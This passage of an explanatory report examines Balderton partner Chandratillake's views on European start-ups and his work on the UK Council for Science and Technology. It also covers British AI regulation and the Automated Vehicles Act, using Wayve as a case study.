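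Balderton is in talks to raise $1.5 billion, with $500 million for an early-stage fund and $1 billion for a growth fund, according to a Bloomberg report summarised on 2 December in *Revolut backer Balderton reportedly raising $1.5B for two new funds* (Dina, 2026). The firm raised $1.3 billion for a similar pair of funds in 2024, at the time the most any European venture firm had raised. The planned growth fund would be smaller than Wayve's Series D alone, and Balderton would have to spread it over many companies. A firm of that size can co-lead such a round, as Balderton did in 2026, but it cannot replace SoftBank.

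### Founders and universities

Chandratillake was already optimistic about Europe when he joined Balderton in 2014. He told City A.M.'s *Blinkx founder joins Balderton Capital to lead startup funding* that over ten years Europe had gone from being "a difficult place for entrepreneurs" to having many interesting young companies. In an undated profile, Ingenia's *Natural born code writer*, he said it almost didn't matter in Silicon Valley whether a company succeeded, because another would be along five minutes later. In Europe, success "felt more important", and this helped draw his family back. That is a good reason for an ambitious person to move to London, but Silicon Valley's steady supply of new companies is a strength for the economy as a whole, since staff and investors can quickly move on from a failure.

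Olson reports that fewer than 10% of European venture capitalists have founded a company, compared with 60% in Silicon Valley. Chandratillake is one of the few in Europe who have.

His most detailed remarks on talent come from his January 2023 interview with Lewin. She wrote that he thought too few Cambridge students had become interested in starting companies, but his own comparison with Stanford was mainly about who starts them. In Cambridge, he said, many founders are still professors, PhDs or postgraduates in subjects such as computer science and biology. At Stanford, and to some extent at MIT, historians and business students start companies too, which produces "a much healthier mix" of businesses. He had backed only three companies from the Cambridge area, partly because the city is strongest in biotech, where Balderton invests less.

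Wayve shows both the strength and the narrowness he described. Two doctoral students founded it, and it drew on research that had begun long before. The University of Cambridge's *Meet Alex Kendall* traces part of that work to 2007, when Toyota funded a project to hand-label every pixel in images of city streets so that software could learn to tell roads from people and buildings. Two of the researchers who built on it, Vijay Badrinarayanan and Jamie Shotton, later took senior jobs at Wayve. A historian with a good business idea could not have started this company alone, so a wider mix of founders would probably produce more new consumer and business software firms than new companies like Wayve.

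Dealroom's figures suggest that Europe has enough AI specialists and new companies. Dealroom counts about 325,000 specialists and about 900 new venture-backed AI companies a year in both Europe and the United States. But American start-ups are roughly three times as likely to reach a value of $1 billion or annual revenue of $100 million. Also, 53% of Europe's specialists work in traditional industries, compared with 40% of American specialists. The larger difference appears after a company has started, though Chandratillake's wish for more kinds of founders may be sensible.

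Making shares in start-ups easier to sell can help attract specialists to them. In July 2026, Wayve employees sold $85 million of shares on the London Stock Exchange's market for private companies, without having to wait for the company to float or be taken over. Young (2026), in *Wayve staff cash in $85m in UK's first private market share sale*, described the sale as a British first.

Chandratillake also told Lewin that British universities raise far too little from former students. He sits on a board that advises on Cambridge's endowment investments, and said they "haven't tapped into a fraction" of what they could, compared with the big private universities in America. Lewin wanted more gifts like the one from Michael Moritz, a partner at the American venture firm Sequoia, who gave Oxford £75 million in 2012 to support students from low-income families.

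He was more positive about intellectual property. He thought Imperial, Oxford, Cambridge, Edinburgh and ETH Zurich were doing better than people usually gave them credit for, although founders often complain that universities demand too large a share of companies based on their research. He said founders in Cambridge's computer science department can keep all the rights to their work. Kendall, who studied in the engineering department, has said that Cambridge let him start a company and raise venture capital while keeping a research post, and that many other universities would not have. Both men benefited from Cambridge, and their accounts don't cover the experience of founders whose universities turned them down or asked for too much.

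Chandratillake is not known to have directly compared Europe with the United States since that interview. In later statements he praises European companies, Wayve above all, without discussing where their growth capital comes from.

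## British policy: the Council for Science and Technology and self-driving law

Chandratillake advised the British government for about seven years as a member of the Council for Science and Technology (CST), whose members come from science, engineering and business. During that time, the CST recommended changes to how Britain regulates new technology, the government chose not to copy the EU's general AI law, and Parliament passed a detailed law on self-driving vehicles. Ministers have cited Wayve as proof that their approach works.

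### His official role

Theresa May, then Prime Minister, appointed Chandratillake to the Council for Science and Technology in September 2017, according to the council's announcement. Its members already included another venture capitalist, Anne Glover of Amadeus Capital Partners, and Mike Lynch, the founder of Autonomy.

The post is unpaid and takes one or two days a month. The Council for Science and Technology's *Ways of working* (2024) sets a maximum of six years, but Chandratillake stayed longer and was still attending in June 2024, according to the council's *meeting summary, June 2024* (2024). Balderton says he left that year, and on 3 February 2025 the council removed him from its register of interests as a former member. The rules require members to declare their interests and withdraw from discussions where they have a conflict, which matters for someone with a financial interest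 in Wayve.

The CST is easy to confuse with the AI Council, a separate committee that the government set up in 2019. The AI Council advised on AI in defence, data ethics, skills and regulation, and encouraged businesses to use the technology. It held its final meeting on 21 June 2023. Chandratillake is not on its first membership list, in the UK government's *Leading experts appointed to AI Council*, or on the later list on the government's *AI Council* page. Some people served on both bodies. Mark Walport co-chaired the CST when Chandratillake joined and later sat on the AI Council. Priya Lakhani moved from the AI Council to the CST, and her name was added to the CST's register on the day Chandratillake's was removed.

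James Wise, Chandratillake's fellow partner at Balderton, chairs the government's Sovereign AI Unit, a £500 million fund for British AI companies. He defended it against critics in Sifted's *James Wise on why the Sovereign AI Unit criticism is wrong*. Chandratillake has no known role in the unit, and Wise's defence of it is not evidence of Chandratillake's views.

### What the CST advised during his term

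The CST usually gives its advice in a letter to the Prime Minister. Small groups of members do much of the work, and the council tries to reach a consensus. Its minutes do not record who said what, and members sit as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. A letter from Chandratillake's term therefore shows what the council was willing to recommend, but he may have argued for it, gone along with it or had little to do with it.

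The letter closest to AI regulation is the Council for Science and Technology's *Reforming the governance of technological innovation* (2018). It made four recommendations:

- Set up a team to look ahead for technologies that will need new rules, with AI in medicine as one priority.
- Consider guidance, codes of practice and standards alongside formal regulation, and use broad principles where rigid rules would date quickly.
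- Give innovators and investors a single place to ask about regulation, since they may have to deal with several regulators.
- Test new methods of regulation, such as sandboxes, and spread the ones that work.

The CST wanted Britain to move early, partly to attract investment and partly to influence other countries' rules. But it did not call for deregulation, and it warned that uncertainty about the rules can drive investors away. It also wanted ministers to examine the ethics of machine autonomy early.

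Clark (2018), then Business Secretary, accepted the advice within weeks. The Government Office for Science's *A review of the Council for Science and Technology* (2021) found that the government had enacted all four recommendations. That office also supplies the CST's staff, so its review was not independent, but it did report that the government had left at least one recommendation undone from each of the other two letters it examined. The Innogen Institute's *Reforming the governance of technological innovation in the UK* names Joyce Tait, who joined the CST alongside Chandratillake, as a key contributor to the 2018 work. Chandratillake is not known to have helped draft it.

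A month later, the Council for Science and Technology discussed regulation again in *A global endeavour* (2018). It saw Brexit as a chance to offer investors "a faster, more flexible regulatory system", but added that continued alignment with EU rules would be important for research and trade. Those aims can conflict, because a British start-up gains little from flexible rules at home if most of its customers are in the EU and it has to meet EU rules anyway.

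The CST discussed AI when it met its American counterpart in Washington in March 2024. Chandratillake attended, according to the Council for Science and Technology's *joint meeting summary, March 2024* (2024). In the Council for Science and Technology's *Joint Statement to Leaders* (2024), the two councils encouraged international cooperation on AI and safe access to data, and urged careful thought about how much public money should go into AI research when private companies were driving development. They did not mention the EU AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved the day before.

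The CST has also advised on finance for growing companies, which Wayve had to seek abroad. At a meeting after Chandratillake's departure, the council reviewed four years of this advice and decided to stop giving it, so that the government would have time to act on it.

Several documents from the Council for Science and Technology (CST) seem relevant to Chandratillake but fall outside his term. The council gave its advice on AI chip design in July 2025, after he had left, and published it a month later as *Building a sovereign AI chip design industry in the UK* (2025). It published its letters on driverless vehicles in 2015 and on robotics and AI in 2016, before he joined.

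### Slow government and the talent visa

In January 2023, Chandratillake told Lewin that government moves slowly and then all at once, and gave the global talent visa as an example of a change that had worked. The visa lets leading or promising people in fields such as science and digital technology work in Britain without a sponsoring employer. He said it had taken "about four or five years' worth of effort" and that many Balderton companies were now using it.

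The CST had addressed the same problem in an October 2018 letter, in which it asked for a fast, flexible and cheap visa system for skilled workers. As evidence of how hard hiring had become, it cited a survey in which 70% of technology companies said recruitment was getting more difficult each year. The footnote cites a Balderton website. Chandratillake is the most likely person to have suggested the survey, but nothing published confirms that he did.

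Skidmore (2019), then science minister, replied that the government was doubling the places on an older visa for exceptional talent to 2,000 a year. That August the new Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, announced a fast-track visa for elite scientists (Yeager, *UK Announces Fast-Track Visa to Recruit Top Scientists*). The global talent visa opened in February 2020, sixteen months after the CST's letter. Chandratillake's four or five years must therefore include earlier lobbying or later work to improve the scheme.

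A visa is also an easier test than technology regulation, because ministers can change the immigration rules without a new Act of Parliament, whereas a new system of licences and penalties for AI companies would normally need one. Complaints about hiring from abroad continued after the new visa was introduced. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee wrote to ministers twice in early 2025 about visas for scientists and engineers, the second time in *concern about visas for STEM talent* (2025).

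### The pro-innovation approach

Two months after Chandratillake's interview, the government set out its plan for AI in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own sectors instead of proposing a general AI law. The principles were safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way for people to challenge decisions. At first, regulators had no new legal duty to follow them. The AI Council played a key role in developing the white paper, according to the UK government's *AI Council* (2023).

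Software that sorts CVs is an example of how the British and EU approaches differ. In Britain, its maker and the employers who use it must obey equality and data protection law, and a regulator or a rejected applicant can take action if the software discriminates. The AI Act's high-risk duties will add checks and paperwork before the software goes on sale. The British approach costs a small company less at the start, but the company must work out how several older laws apply to its product, and problems may emerge only after the software has harmed someone.

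Ministers kept this approach after the change of government in 2024. Keir Starmer called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" in the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). In a 2026 template letter titled *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, ministers told regulators to publish plans by May for helping companies use AI safely and to remove unnecessary barriers.

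The approach resembles the CST's 2018 advice in its use of principles and existing regulators. The resemblance is not enough to attribute the approach to Chandratillake, or even clearly to the CST, because the council recommended principles and codes to supplement formal rules where such rules were needed. The EU also uses standards and sandboxes.

### What the Automated Vehicles Act requires

Britain did write a new law for self-driving vehicles, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies to England, Wales and Scotland. The government must authorise a vehicle before a company can market it as self-driving, and the vehicle must be able to drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. Ministers must write safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

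The Act also sets out who is responsible when no person is driving. For each authorised vehicle, a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is accountable to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but must take over when the system issues a valid request. If nobody on board has that role, a licensed operator oversees the journey. A company that hides safety information from the regulator, or gives false information, commits an offence.

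An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. When a self-driving car causes a crash, the insurer normally pays the victim, who does not first have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The government has brought the 2024 Act into force slowly. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected start of the full system. In June 2025 the government moved small commercial pilots without a safety driver forward by a year, to spring 2026 (UK government, 2025). The permit rules for passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). The full system would therefore start about nine years after the first Act, which fits Chandratillake's description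 of slow government better than his description of sudden change.

The pilots have demanding conditions. According to Shoosmiths' *Automated vehicles*, the operator must register the vehicle so that a specific legal entity is responsible for it, and must get a separate permit to carry passengers. Many vehicles will also need a special order. Operators must submit plans for safety and for handling incidents, and in London they need Transport for London's consent. Mondaq's *Self-driving vehicles take to the road* reported that Transport for London's commissioner, Andy Lord, doubted that any self-driving vehicle then operating in Britain met the capital's requirements. Wayve's Uber service still has a driver on board, so it does not show that the company can meet the conditions for driverless pilots.

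### Wayve as evidence for the government's approach

After Wayve's Series C round in May 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the funding showed that pro-innovation regulation works. Then Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called it proof that "our plan for the economy is working", according to Computer Weekly's *Government jumps on Wayve self-drive funding boost*. Chandratillake is not known to have credited British regulation for the round.

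The Automated Vehicles Act was still a bill at the time, so any appeal it had for investors rested on what they expected it to do. Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, said the bill gave investors confidence, and he had presumably discussed it with them. But he had also worked with the government on the bill, and Wayve needed the government's approval to run driverless cars.

The rules that did apply were those for trials. A government code of practice lets a company test on public roads if it takes responsibility for safety, without what the department called "onerous regulatory processes and red tape". Kendall said this had helped Wayve develop its technology quickly. That is believable, since Wayve has tested in London since 2019, but it better explains why the company could develop in Britain than why foreign investors put so much money into it. They were investing in software that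 Wayve hopes to sell to carmakers around the world. American rivals have also raised large sums, although rules in the United States differ from state to state.

The government was also using "pro-innovation" to describe two very different kinds of regulation. For AI in general, the term meant flexible principles and no new law. For self-driving cars, the government was about to introduce compulsory authorisation, operator licences and criminal offences. If the bill did attract investors to Wayve, that shows investors will accept strict rules when the route to market is clear. Katie Fisher, a Wayve vice president, made that argument in City AM's *Wayve* in June 2026, praising Britain's nationwide system because it lets developers "know with confidence that they have a path" to putting vehicles on the road.

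Supporters of the AI Act make a similar case for consistent European rules. The Wayve example is only limited support for that case, because a law about one kind of product can be much more specific than an Act that covers recruitment, credit and surgical robots. It is also weak evidence on whether Britain's approach to AI is better than the EU's. For cars, a fairer comparison would be with European vehicle law. Fisher called Britain the first country with a nationwide system for self-driving vehicles, but Germany passed a national law in 2021 that allows driverless vehicles in approved areas.
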